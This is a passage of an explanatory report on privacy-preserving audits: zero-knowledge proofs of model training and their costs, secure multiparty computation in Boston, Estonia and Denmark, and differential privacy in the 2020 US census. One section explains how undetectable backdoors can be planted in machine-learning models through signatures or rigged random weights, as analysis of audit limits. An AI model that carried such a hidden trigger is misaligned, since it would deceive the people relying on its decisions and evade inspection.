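Suppose the photographer wants to know whether a flower classifier was trained on her picture of a tulip. The developer has already published commitments to its 1,020 training images and proved that the committed weights came from them. She and the developer agree on a program that reduces each image to numerical features and compares them with the features of her picture. The developer runs the program and proves that every committed image differs from hers. She learns that the set contains no match, and nothing else about the other photographers' work.

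The team ran this audit on a public flower dataset for $108, or about ten cents an image. At the rental price they used, that pays for roughly 84 hours on one cloud machine. The photographer also needs proof of the training, which seems to be a separate expense. Without that proof, the developer could run the audit on a clean set of images that weren't used to train the model.

The program also needs a threshold for how different two images must be to count as distinct. A test that flags only near-identical images might miss a cropped copy, while a looser one might flag any red tulip. The proof guarantees that the developer applied the agreed threshold, but the two sides still have to choose a sensible one.

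The cost of answering other questions varied widely. Checking whether a recommender was hiding a particular film required proving how the film ranked against a random sample of others, which cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1. Checking how the recommendations would have changed under different training required proving the training twice, which cost $8,456.

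### Kaizen and its successors

ZkAudit's evidence grows with the length of the run because every step adds more proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that avoids this growth. Each new proof covers both the latest step and the validity of the previous proof, so the last one covers the entire run. However long the run, the proof is 1.63 megabytes and the verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds.

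Kaizen's test model was VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on a batch of 16 images took 15 minutes, so proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days at that rate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that Kaizen leaves out softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.

Later systems have superseded both designs and handle much larger models, mostly by proving a smaller part of the training. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves single steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. LoRA adjusts a finished language model with relatively little computation by freezing its original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Each step used one example and took between 122 and 249 seconds to prove on one NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100. The paper describes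 this as about 1,000 times slower than the step itself, but its figures for the smallest model, 0.89 seconds without a proof and 122 with one, give a factor of 137.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers longer runs, though it also proves only the training of small additions to a model. Each step takes 16.8 seconds to prove in its less demanding setting, and the proofs for 10,000 steps are combined into one that a laptop can check in 132 milliseconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) could not find a model size in the paper. Their November review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, comes from a team that shares a member with VeriLoRA's. VeriLoRA therefore holds the record for model size, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* probably holds the record for run length. None of the systems compared in the review proves pre-training, the long first stage of training a large language model.

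Training is harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas some proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. A proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover's software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fits on one graphics processor only because it handles the layers one at a time.

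### The distance to a frontier run

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much computation it would take to prove a frontier run, the training of one of the most capable models. Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text, and the proof took 327 seconds on one A100. For the frontier run, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s.

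The estimate assumes that a LoRA step takes about four operations per parameter per token, that proving time is proportional to the number of operations proved, and that the work can be split perfectly among processors.

- The 327-second proof covered 4 × 13 billion × 2,048, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations per second of proving.
- At this speed, proving the Llama run would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ processor-seconds, or 3.7 million years on one A100.
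- With 16,384 A100s, it would take about 225 years. At an assumed dollar per processor-hour, the bill would be around $32 billion, compared with the $60 million to $120 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite for training such a model.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Full training needs more calculation per token than LoRA, and a model with 405 billion parameters would not fit on one processor, but newer chips and better software would lower the figure. The run is two years old, and newer ones are probably larger.

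The gap in scale between the largest demonstrations and the Llama run is much larger than the cost ratio. One VeriLoRA step contains less than a hundred-billionth of the arithmetic in the Llama run. Even if the model in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* had 13 billion parameters, which is a generous assumption, the Llama run would contain about 36 million times as much arithmetic as its 10,000 steps. Some of that gap exists only because academics have small budgets and so run small proofs. The extra cost of proving is a harder problem, since no developer will pay hundreds of times the price of training to prove that it trained as claimed.

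### Whether newer work answers the objections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's AI development. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the paper estimates that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive and would reveal the model's architecture.

The first figure seems plausible for ZkAudit, which needed up to 328 seconds to prove a step that an ordinary graphics processor finishes in milliseconds. It looks too high for VeriLoRA, though nobody has measured full training of a large model. The objection about architecture applies to ZkAudit, whose designers say it reveals the architecture. Revealing it matters more for a leading language model than for MobileNet, whose design is public.

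Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design meant to meet both objections. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a private specification of the architecture. During the run, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while devices that the auditor has installed on the cables between servers fingerprint the traffic. The auditor later picks training steps at random. The developer reruns them and proves that the results fit the specification and match both sets of fingerprints. The specification is a secret input to the proof, so the auditor can check that the developer followed it without seeing it.

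They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mainly because processors would have to repeat their calculations bit for bit. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has built the system. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, although they say both are increasingly important at the frontier.

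In theory, newer work can hide the architecture. It reduces the overhead largely by proving only a sample of steps and by relying on physical devices that both sides must trust. This gives up part of ZkAudit's original appeal, that its evidence rested on mathematics alone.

### What the verifier learns

After a ZkAudit audit, the verifier knows:

- the model's architecture and the stated training procedure;
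- the number of training items, because the developer publishes one commitment for each;
- that the committed weights came from running this procedure on the committed items;
- the answer to each question the developer agreed to answer.

The verifier doesn't learn what other data the developer holds, so a company with a million pirated photographs can leave them out of the commitment. This is harmless if the photographs had no influence on the model. But the company could train another model on them and use its output to train the audited model, and the audit would find no pirated photographs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their proofs don't protect against manipulated data. In an appendix on auditing Twitter, they say an auditor would need separate checks that the data were valid and that the company had prepared them correctly.

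A developer can also commit to the record of a staged run as easily as a real one, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want devices on the cables to show that the run took place on the cluster under inspection. The devices provide no information about an undeclared cluster elsewhere, a problem discussed in the later section on limits to AI computing.

The verifier also does not learn whether customers are using the committed model, a gap that the Gemini test shared. A further proof could close it by showing that a given answer came from the committed weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for proving a committed model's score on questions that an auditor picks after the commitment is made.

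Finally, the photographer's audit covers only one photograph. It doesn't show whether the model is biased or whether the training set contains medical records. The developer must also be able to refuse questions, since a program that prints the whole dataset would be a valid question, but outsiders may find it hard to tell a reasonable refusal from an evasive one. And someone allowed to ask a harmless question about every flower photograph on the web could combine the answers to rebuild much of the training set, even though each proof would still be zero-knowledge.

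### Doubts that full access would not remove

Some doubt would remain even without secrecy, because an inspector with the weights could still miss a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans, and the firm keeps a key that can turn any refusal into an approval.

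One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The firm adds a check that reverses the model's decision whenever the fine details of an application contain a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. A tester who found an application on which the altered and original models disagreed would in effect have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Testing therefore can't expose the backdoor, although someone who read the model's code might notice the check.

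Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The firm picks numbers that look random but contain a pattern only it knows, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Provably, no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honest one unless the test can also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof doesn't extend to large language models, but it shows that reading every weight can't, in general, rule out a backdoor.

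A proof of training can sometimes do better than such an inspection. The firm's trick depends on choosing the "random" numbers itself, so proving that it trained correctly from those numbers wouldn't help the bank. Drawing the numbers from a public source would block the trick. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, citing this work, use public randomness to fix the order of the training data for a similar reason. A developer that starts from random weights would need to draw those publicly too. Even then, doctored training data could introduce a backdoor.

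### Answers to the four questions

ZkAudit kept the model's weights and training data secret from everyone except the developer, but it did not hide the architecture. The researchers used public datasets and acted as the developer themselves, so the test involved no real secrets.

The proofs disclosed the architecture, the size of the dataset and the answer to each query. A company might accept this for one copyright query but be less willing to do so for thousands of them, or for a model whose design was a trade secret.

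Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their audits "trustless", but the verifier still relies on the proof software and the usual cryptographic assumptions. The version they tested also uses a set of shared numbers that more than 75 participants helped generate, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Relying on all this requires much less trust than giving an auditor the data. In practice, a photographer would also need reason to believe that the committed data were complete and that the committed model was the one on sale.

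The fourth question has no real answer here, because no company opened its model to a sceptical outsider. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that trusted third parties are rarely practical for such audits. Yet they compare their costs with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit, in which outsiders routinely read confidential books. ZkAudit shows that zero-knowledge audits can ease the trade-off between oversight and secrecy for small models, but it provides no evidence that a developer who had refused an ordinary auditor would agree to one.

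## Joint statistics on wages, taxes and crop bids

Employers in Boston refused to hand their pay records to any outsider, but agreed to take part once researchers offered them secure multiparty computation. This is close to the evidence that the zero-knowledge audits lacked. Researchers have made similar claims for a study of Estonian tax records and an auction among Danish sugar-beet farmers. All three protected real secrets and produced results people wanted.

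### Why Boston's employers refused

In 2013 Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, set up a taskforce on women's employment, which led to the Boston Women's Workforce Council. More than 50 large employers signed its compact, promising to review their own practices and contribute data to a public report. According to Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, the chief executives signed, but their lawyers and personnel managers wouldn't let the pay data leave the companies' servers. Boston University's *Computational Thinking Breaks a Logjam* explains that the figures could help competitors, embarrass the company and help employees sue over unequal pay.

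A trusted third party could have collected the data, but none would take the job, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, the university's own team. *PETs in Practice*, a case study for the Open Data Institute by Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), adds that the organisations the council approached also feared litigation. Christina Knowles, the council's director at the time, said the council had spent more than a year consulting experts without finding a method. It then met Azer Bestavros, a computer scientist at the university, who proposed one.

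Nearly all of this comes from people who built or ran the project, and the Open Data Institute's account relies partly on interviews with them. But Knowles and the university described the deadlock in 2015, before the project had any success, and the accounts are consistent.

### Splitting a payroll in two

Bestavros's method is a form of additive secret sharing. Suppose three employers pay their female staff 120, 250 and 430 million dollars a year. They agree to count as if on a clock with 1,000 positions, so that 0 follows 999. Each employer picks a random number from 0 to 999 as the council's share. The university's share is the number that, added to the council's share on this clock, gives that employer's payroll figure in millions.

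| Employer | True total | Council's share | University's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 731 | 389 |
| B | 250 | 64 | 186 |
| C | 430 | 905 | 525 |
| Sum on the clock | 800 | 700 | 100 |

A's shares add up to 1,120, which is 120 on the clock. The council adds up its column and gets 700, the university gets 100, and the two sums add up to the correct joint total of 800. The university learns nothing about A from 389, because every possible total from 0 to 999 goes with exactly one council share, and all the council shares are equally likely. Repeating the procedure for men's pay and for headcounts gives the average pay of each sex.

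The clock has to be bigger than the largest possible sum. When Lapets and colleagues adapted the software for Boston's chamber of commerce in 2018, one company's figure exceeded the limit of about 4.3 billion. They moved everyone's shares to a larger clock without seeing the figure, though they learned that it was above the limit.

In the deployed system, staff enter their employer's figures in a spreadsheet on a web page. The browser splits each figure into shares and encrypts the council's share with the council's public key, so the university can store it but not read it. If the council and the university pooled their shares, they could read every employer's totals. Lapets and colleagues assume that they won't, because both want the project to succeed. Himmelsbach and colleagues add that collusion would ruin their reputations and expose them to lawsuits.

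The two organisations have since become more closely linked. In 2015 the council was based at Simmons College, but Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) describes it as "housed at BU". Nobody has suggested that they collude, but the protection depends on keeping the two sets of shares apart, and a court order or a break-in at one university might now expose both.

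### When the right answer gives the secret away

If employer C drops out and the council publishes the correct total for A and B, 370 million dollars, each can find the other's figure by subtraction. A subtracts its own 120 million and learns that B pays 250 million. Input privacy has held, since nobody has seen anyone else's shares, but there is no output privacy.

With three employers, any two could pool their figures to find the third's, while with a hundred, ninety-nine would have to do so. A large group is therefore safer, but the council also collects pay data by sex, ethnicity and job level. If only two employers had any Asian women among their executives, each could subtract its own figure from the published total for that group to find the other's. To prevent this, someone has to decide in advance which totals are safe to publish, or add noise to them, as the US Census Bureau did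 for the 2020 census.

### What the wage study found

The Boston Women's Workforce Council has published results about every two years. Its *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* is the main source of the counts for the first four reports. The gap is how much less women earned for each dollar men earned.

| Report | Employers | Employees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 | 23 cents |
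| 2017 | 114 | 166,705 | 25 cents (white women and white men) |
| 2019 | 123 | 136,437 | 30 cents (all women and white men) |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 | unchanged from 2019 |
| 2023 | – | – | 21 cents |
| 2025 | 101 | 125,000 | 12 cents |

The latest round covered about 11% of the area's employees. Its 12-cent gap is for base pay, and the gap rises to 18 cents when performance pay is included. With performance pay, the gap was 30 cents in 2023, and Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) announced a large improvement that year.

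These figures aren't strictly comparable over time, because the comparison groups changed and so did the employers, who take part voluntarily. The Boston Women's Workforce Council (2019) declined to compare that year's gap with 2017's because the later sample contained more executives and professionals. Men's average performance pay fell by 40% between 2023 and 2025, and Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the results, said the data couldn't show why men's wages had fallen.

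An analyst with the raw payrolls could check whether a few high-paying firms had left the study. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the council can't change its questions once a collection session has begun, so under this system someone would have to plan that comparison in advance. Secrecy therefore makes the study somewhat less useful, even when the calculations are correct.

### Estonian students and their taxes

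Of the students who enrolled in computing degrees in Estonia between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that employers were hiring students before they could graduate. To find out, researchers had to link education records with tax records, which Estonian law keeps confidential. In *Students and Taxes* (2016), Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues describe how they linked the records with Sharemind, a system made by their employer, Cybernetica.

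The education ministry and the tax board split 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records into shares and sent them to three servers, run separately by a state information-systems agency, the finance ministry's computing centre and Cybernetica. Unlike the Boston system, Sharemind could sort, match and compare hidden values as well as add them. These operations required a lot of communication between the servers, and just preparing the data for analysis took 384 hours of computing.

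The results gave the universities' theory little support. Although only about 20% of computing students graduated in the period studied, computing students on bachelor's courses didn't work more than students in other subjects, while those on master's courses did. Even in the final year of a bachelor's degree, only 30% of computing students worked for computing companies.

The country's Data Protection Inspectorate decided that the project needed no permission to process personal data because, in its view, an analysis of this kind that released only statistical summaries didn't process any. Researchers at the University of Göttingen later agreed in a legal analysis but declined to generalise, because different questions could make the same system publish facts about identifiable people.

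To avoid processing every taxpayer's records, the education ministry sent the tax board a list of the students' identity numbers outside the protection. The tax board therefore learned whom the study covered, and the two bodies needed a separate contract for the exchange.

The same statisticians carried out a version of this study by ordinary means, although Bogdanov and colleagues write that it "would normally be impossible". The tax board usually releases incomes only for groups of at least three similar people and leaves out anyone who doesn't fit into a group. This rule excluded 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the demographic group, and shifted estimates of how many students worked by 4% to 13%. The data owners first wanted to apply the rule to the tax data as well, which would have excluded 84% to 97%. In slides on an earlier trial, Bogdanov (2015) reported losses of 54% of master's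 students and 78% of doctoral students.

The ordinary method also gave the statistician individuals' merged records, with pseudonyms in place of names. Secure computation included everyone and showed the statistician only summaries, so it did better on both coverage and secrecy. This is good evidence that the technology improved the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it made the study possible, since a cruder version went ahead without it.

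### Bidding for the right to grow beet

In 2008, Danish farmers grew sugar beet under contracts with Danisco, the country's only beet processor. After the European Union cut its subsidies, the industry needed a quick way to transfer contracts to the farmers who could use them most profitably. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the auction they built for this purpose. They believe it was the first large practical use of secure multiparty computation.

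A bid listed how much a farmer would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Danisco could have learned from this list how productive a farm was and used that when it renegotiated the farmer's contract. But Danisco also administered the contracts, some of which secured farmers' debts to the company, so an auction without Danisco was also unacceptable. Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the researchers' project, SIMAP, therefore each ran a server.

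On 14 January 2008 the servers processed the bids of 1,229 farmers. They added up the hidden demand and supply at each of 4,000 prices, then compared the two totals at the middle price. If demand was greater, the right price had to be higher, so they discarded the lower half of the prices and tried the middle of what remained. About twelve comparisons were enough to find the right price. The servers could safely reveal the result of each comparison, because anyone who knew the final price could have worked it out. They then revealed only the quantities that each farmer would trade at that price, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

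The team considered a simpler scheme that would have removed the names from the bids before one party decrypted them. This would have hidden who bid what, but the party decrypting the bids could still have seen how much beet farmers would grow at each possible price. That information is valuable to a monopolist deciding how much to pay for extra production.

In a survey after the farmers had submitted their bids, 78% agreed that it was important to keep the bids confidential. Partisia, a company some of the auction's designers later helped found, reports that 86% were satisfied with the confidentiality they got. Bogetoft and colleagues warn that this isn't an endorsement of the cryptography, which few of the farmers would have understood.

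Any two of the three servers could together have reconstructed the bids. Danisco and DKS were on opposite sides of the negotiations, so a farmer mainly had to trust the researchers not to side with Danisco. This seems a sounder basis for trust than Boston's, where the organisations shared a goal and so may have had little reason to collude, because opposing interests give organisations a reason to watch each other. In Estonia, the organisations running the servers signed a contract not to collude.

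### False figures and honest mistakes

The Boston protocol does not stop an employer from entering false figures. The shares of an invented payroll look as random as the shares of a real one, and the false figures are added to the total. An employer that notices a mistake can resubmit its data while the session is open, but Lapets and colleagues say recovering from a wrong entry is often impossible.

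Employers have little reason to lie, since nobody will see their individual figures. Each also receives a private ranking against the others, which would be useless to a firm that had made up its own numbers. But secrecy also removes most of the risk of getting caught. The arrangement works for a voluntary study but would work badly if the joint total could trigger a penalty, as it might if AI developers had to report how much computing power they used.

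The other two deployments relied on circumstances unrelated to cryptography. Estonian officials supplied records the state had already collected for its own purposes. A Danish farmer who overstated how much he wanted to buy might have had to buy that amount. Bogetoft and colleagues included no defence against bidders who tampered with the software, because they thought the danger too small to justify one.

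Honest mistakes caused more trouble in Estonia. The software treated a missing entry as unknown instead of zero, and most students appeared to have no income. Correcting this took about six days of computing, then more than eight more because an analyst reran the old version by mistake. An analyst also used the wrong codes for the field that showed whether students were still enrolled, had quit or had graduated. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so nobody noticed until late in the study. The statisticians could not redo everything before the agreed date for shutting down the servers, so they had to leave some graphs out of the report.

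A statistician who can see the data will often spot errors like these in minutes. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend publishing a few harmless totals during the analysis as a check, which means disclosing slightly more to trust the result.

### Did the technology make it possible?

In Boston, secure computation removed a real obstacle, but the project also took a good deal of other work. After leaving office, Menino co-founded a research centre at Boston University. Its director, Katharine Lusk, had created the council while working for him, and she introduced the council to Bestavros. The first deployment took two years, much of it spent persuading companies and training their staff. The team chose a method simple enough to explain to executives and made it run in an ordinary browser. Company lawyers still insisted that the university sign a nondisclosure agreement, although the university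 would never see the data the agreement covered.

Even so, only 114 of the more than 225 employers that had joined by the time of the 2017 report supplied data for it, and in 2019 about half of signatories did. The council's director, Kim Borman, has given two reasons why employers take part. In 2023 she credited software that "ensures against hacking and keeps the information secure". In 2026 she said, "Employers, large and small, trust us", because the council doesn't blame them. Both reasons are probably true, but the second would also apply to any discreet institution that had been willing to hold the data.

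The Danish evidence is weaker. The organisers considered paying a consultancy to run the auction but decided it was too expensive, whereas the researchers worked for free. The researchers acknowledge that the chance of a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not", was a major attraction. They also argue that, whoever ran the auction, the two sides might have spent a long time negotiating who could see the bids. This is plausible but was never tested.

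Estonia's regulator accepted the technology only after months of explanation. The finance ministry's computing centre inspected the source code but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on other researchers having reviewed it. Every organisation involved then needed contracts.

### Why there are still so few

Himmelsbach and colleagues wrote in 2024 that full deployments were "still relatively rare", which they blamed on the difficulty of adapting a protocol to each new use with so few precedents to copy. Most of the cost in Boston was staff time rather than computation, much as in the rehearsal for the Gemini tests. Research grants helped pay for all three projects. An organisation without a university to do the work at a reduced price may find it easier to hire an accountant and sign a contract.

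The technology can also stay in use for years without spreading widely. According to Partisia, the beet auction ran every year until 2015, when the industry no longer needed it. Boston's study continues, but its latest round included 33 fewer employers than the one in 2021. In one newer project, Buxbaum et al. used secure computation to estimate Americans' political preferences from web-browsing records around the 2024 election.

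Massachusetts is now extending Boston's system to the whole state. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*, the state chose the university's platform in a competition, and the partnership began in January 2025. This is a sign of real demand, but the technology is no longer needed to persuade employers to share wage data, because a new law requires those with 100 or more workers to submit it. Britain already requires employers with more than 250 workers to report on their pay gaps. Secure computation can make such laws easier to accept, but a legislature can obtain the figures without it.

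### Answers to the four questions

Boston's employers kept their payrolls secret from the university, the council and one another. In Estonia, the statisticians and the organisations running the servers saw no individual records except those the state bodies already held and the list of students that the tax board received. Danish farmers hid from Danisco how much they would have traded at any price other than the final one.

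The Boston study disclosed the area's wage gaps and gave each participant its private ranking. The Estonian study released statistics without added noise and relied on limiting the statisticians' queries to protect individuals. The Danish auction revealed the price and the quantity each farmer traded, which Danisco needed anyway to administer the contracts.

All the participants had to trust the software, and to trust the organisations running the servers not to collude. This is much easier than trusting one organisation with everything, if the organisations are independent. Anyone who used the results also had to trust the contributors to enter true figures, which the technology did nothing to ensure.

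Without secure computation, Boston's voluntary study would probably not have happened when it did, because employers had refused to share their data and no third party would hold it. The Estonian study would have gone ahead with a smaller, biased sample and more exposure of personal records. The Danish industry badly needed its auction and would probably have found another, more expensive way to run one, perhaps after a long argument over who could see the bids.

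## Differential privacy in the 2020 United States census

US residents must answer the census by law, so the Census Bureau, unlike Boston's wage researchers, doesn't have to persuade anyone to share their data. Its difficulty is in publishing the results, because states need detailed figures to draw voting districts, but a federal statute forbids the Bureau to publish data that identify a respondent. For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise to its tables under the rules of differential privacy, which quantify how much confidentiality is lost with each gain in accuracy.

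Boston's employers could sometimes have found one another's figures by subtracting their own from a total, but an outsider can sometimes work out a firm's figures from published totals alone. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing any single firm, the Bureau publishes only totals for pairs of firms. Suppose the two breweries employ 32 people, the two South Bend firms employ 28, and the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 20. Adding 32 and 20 counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend firms' 28 leaves 24, which is twice the North Bend brewery's workforce, so the brewery employs 12 people.

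### Epsilon and the size of the noise

A publication procedure M satisfies differential privacy with privacy-loss parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The simplest way to publish a count under this rule is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number x to the true count, with probability density (ε/2)·e^(−ε|x|). Each additional unit of error is less likely by a factor of e^ε. If a block has 30 residents, a published figure of 33 requires an error of 3. If it has 31, the same figure requires an error of 2, which is e^ε times as likely. One person can change a count by at most one, and can therefore change the probability of any published figure by at most this factor, so the mechanism satisfies the definition.

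The standard deviation of the noise, roughly its typical size, is √2/ε. It doesn't depend on how many people are in the count.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 people | 14 people |
| As a share of a county of 30,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| As a share of a block of 30 | 5% | 47% |
| Highest confidence an attacker can reach, starting from 50% | 73% | 52% |

The last row is for an attacker who initially thinks a certain person is 50% likely to live on the block. With an epsilon of 0.1, this attacker learns almost nothing from the published count. The noise would be too small for people planning county services to notice, but it would make the block's count useless.

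Privacy losses also add up. Ten counts of the same people, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a combined epsilon of 1. The Bureau must therefore divide a fixed total, its privacy-loss budget, among all the tables it wants to publish, and every extra table makes the others noisier.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

A better method of protection can't remove this conflict. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), three years before Dwork and her colleagues defined differential privacy. They considered a database holding one secret yes-or-no answer for each of n people. An attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group said yes, and the database's keeper can add some error to each reply. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, the attacker can work out nearly everyone's answer by asking about random groups, with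 only moderately more than n questions.

For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of two or three people would offer no real protection. The attacker looks for any list of 10,000 answers that fits all the replies. A list that is wrong about many people will give a badly wrong total for some of the random groups, so it won't fit. After enough questions, only lists that are almost entirely right remain.

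The keeper can prevent this only by making larger errors or answering fewer questions. The result applies whatever the source of the errors, including rounding, noise and methods not yet invented. Repeated yes-or-no answers about a single secret quantity similarly narrow it down. A census that publishes many accurate tables must therefore reveal something about the people in them. Differential privacy lets the publisher limit and measure how much they reveal.

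### The Bureau's attack on its own data

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each of the country's 309 million residents. To find out whether these statistics exposed information about individuals, its staff treated several billion of them as a set of simultaneous equations. For each block, a computer found a list of residents, with their sex, age, race and ethnicity, that matched the published tables.

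John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave the results in a 2021 court declaration. The reconstructed records matched the confidential ones on every characteristic for 46% of the population, or 71% if the age could be off by a year. Bureau staff then used commercial databases to attach names to the records. They matched names to 138 million people, and 52 million of those matches (17% of the population) were correct. An attacker with names and addresses as good as the Bureau's own could have correctly identified 179 million people, or 58%.

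Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they simulated an attacker who filled each block with people of random age and sex. On a typical block, about 53% of these invented people matched a real resident. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right about 78% of the time. Together, the two guesses would match about 41% of people on every characteristic, close to the Bureau's 46%. The names in the Bureau's experiment were also wrong more often than right, and an attacker without the confidential file couldn't have told which were correct.

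Abowd and his colleagues replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They showed that for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents fitted the tables, so an attacker would know the list was right. They also looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, all of whom Ruggles and Van Riper's method gets wrong by design. In the blocks with perfect reconstructions, the Bureau's attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of these people with 95% accuracy.

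This is a good answer, because members of small minorities have the most to fear from exposure and are the hardest to guess by chance. But 3.4 million people are about 1% of the population, so the danger was much narrower than it appeared from the figure of 179 million. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that most of the original matches didn't demonstrate this danger.

### How the 2020 system spread its noise

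The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm took separate noisy counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, because summing noisy block counts would have produced larger errors in the totals for bigger areas. If the noise in each block had a standard deviation of 14, the total for 100 blocks would have a standard deviation of 140, while a direct count of the same area would need noise with a standard deviation of only 14. The algorithm drew its noise from a bell-shaped distribution of whole numbers instead of the Laplace distribution.

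Some of the noisy counts were negative, and the counts for smaller areas didn't add up to those for larger ones. The algorithm corrected both problems from the top down. It first set the national figures, then found state figures that were as close as possible to the noisy ones, were not negative and added up to the national figures. It repeated this at each level down to the block. The Bureau left a few figures exact, including each state's total population and the number of homes on each block.

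The corrections made the tables consistent but introduced some bias. Raising negative counts to zero adds people to nearly empty places, and other places must lose people to keep the total right. In 2022, Michael Wines of the *New York Times* reported on a Chicago block that has 14 residents in the published data but consists entirely of a bend in the Chicago River.

In June 2021, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, made up of the Bureau's senior executives, set epsilon at 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Users had complained that a trial version that April, which used 12.2, was too inaccurate. The committee wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people to be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time.

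These are very large values of epsilon. At 17.14, the formal limit allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 28 million, which is hardly a limit. The actual protection was stronger because the Bureau divided the budget among geographic levels. States received 35% of the budget for data about people, block groups 31%, and blocks only 4%. For an attacker who already knows someone's block group and wants to find the exact block, only the 4% matters, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 3. Even so, the committee gave up a good deal of guaranteed privacy to get usable maps.

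### Redistricting and Alabama's lawsuit

In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021), Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the 2010 census as originally published with the same census after it had gone through trial versions of the new system. They then used both sets of data to simulate large numbers of district maps. The new system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. These errors could add up when mapmakers combined precincts, and they made it impossible to equalize district populations as precisely as courts usually expect.

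The team also found that it could predict voters' races from their names and addresses about as well with the noisy data as with the old. Dwork, Nissim and other specialists replied that this was not a breach of privacy, and that differential privacy was never meant to prevent such predictions. The predictions use general patterns, such as which surnames are common in which neighbourhoods, and would work equally well for someone who had never filled in the census form.

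The complaint about equal districts is more serious, but it depends on the original figures being right. The Bureau's follow-up survey suggested that the 2020 census missed about 3.5% of Florida's population. At that rate, it would have missed some 26,000 people in a congressional district of 760,000, far more than the error the noise could cause.

Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the noise would give it false figures for its districts. In June, a three-judge federal court refused to block the method because the Bureau hadn't yet released the data and the harm was speculative. Alabama dropped the case in September, before the court ruled on whether differential privacy was lawful.

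### The courts and the ban of 2026

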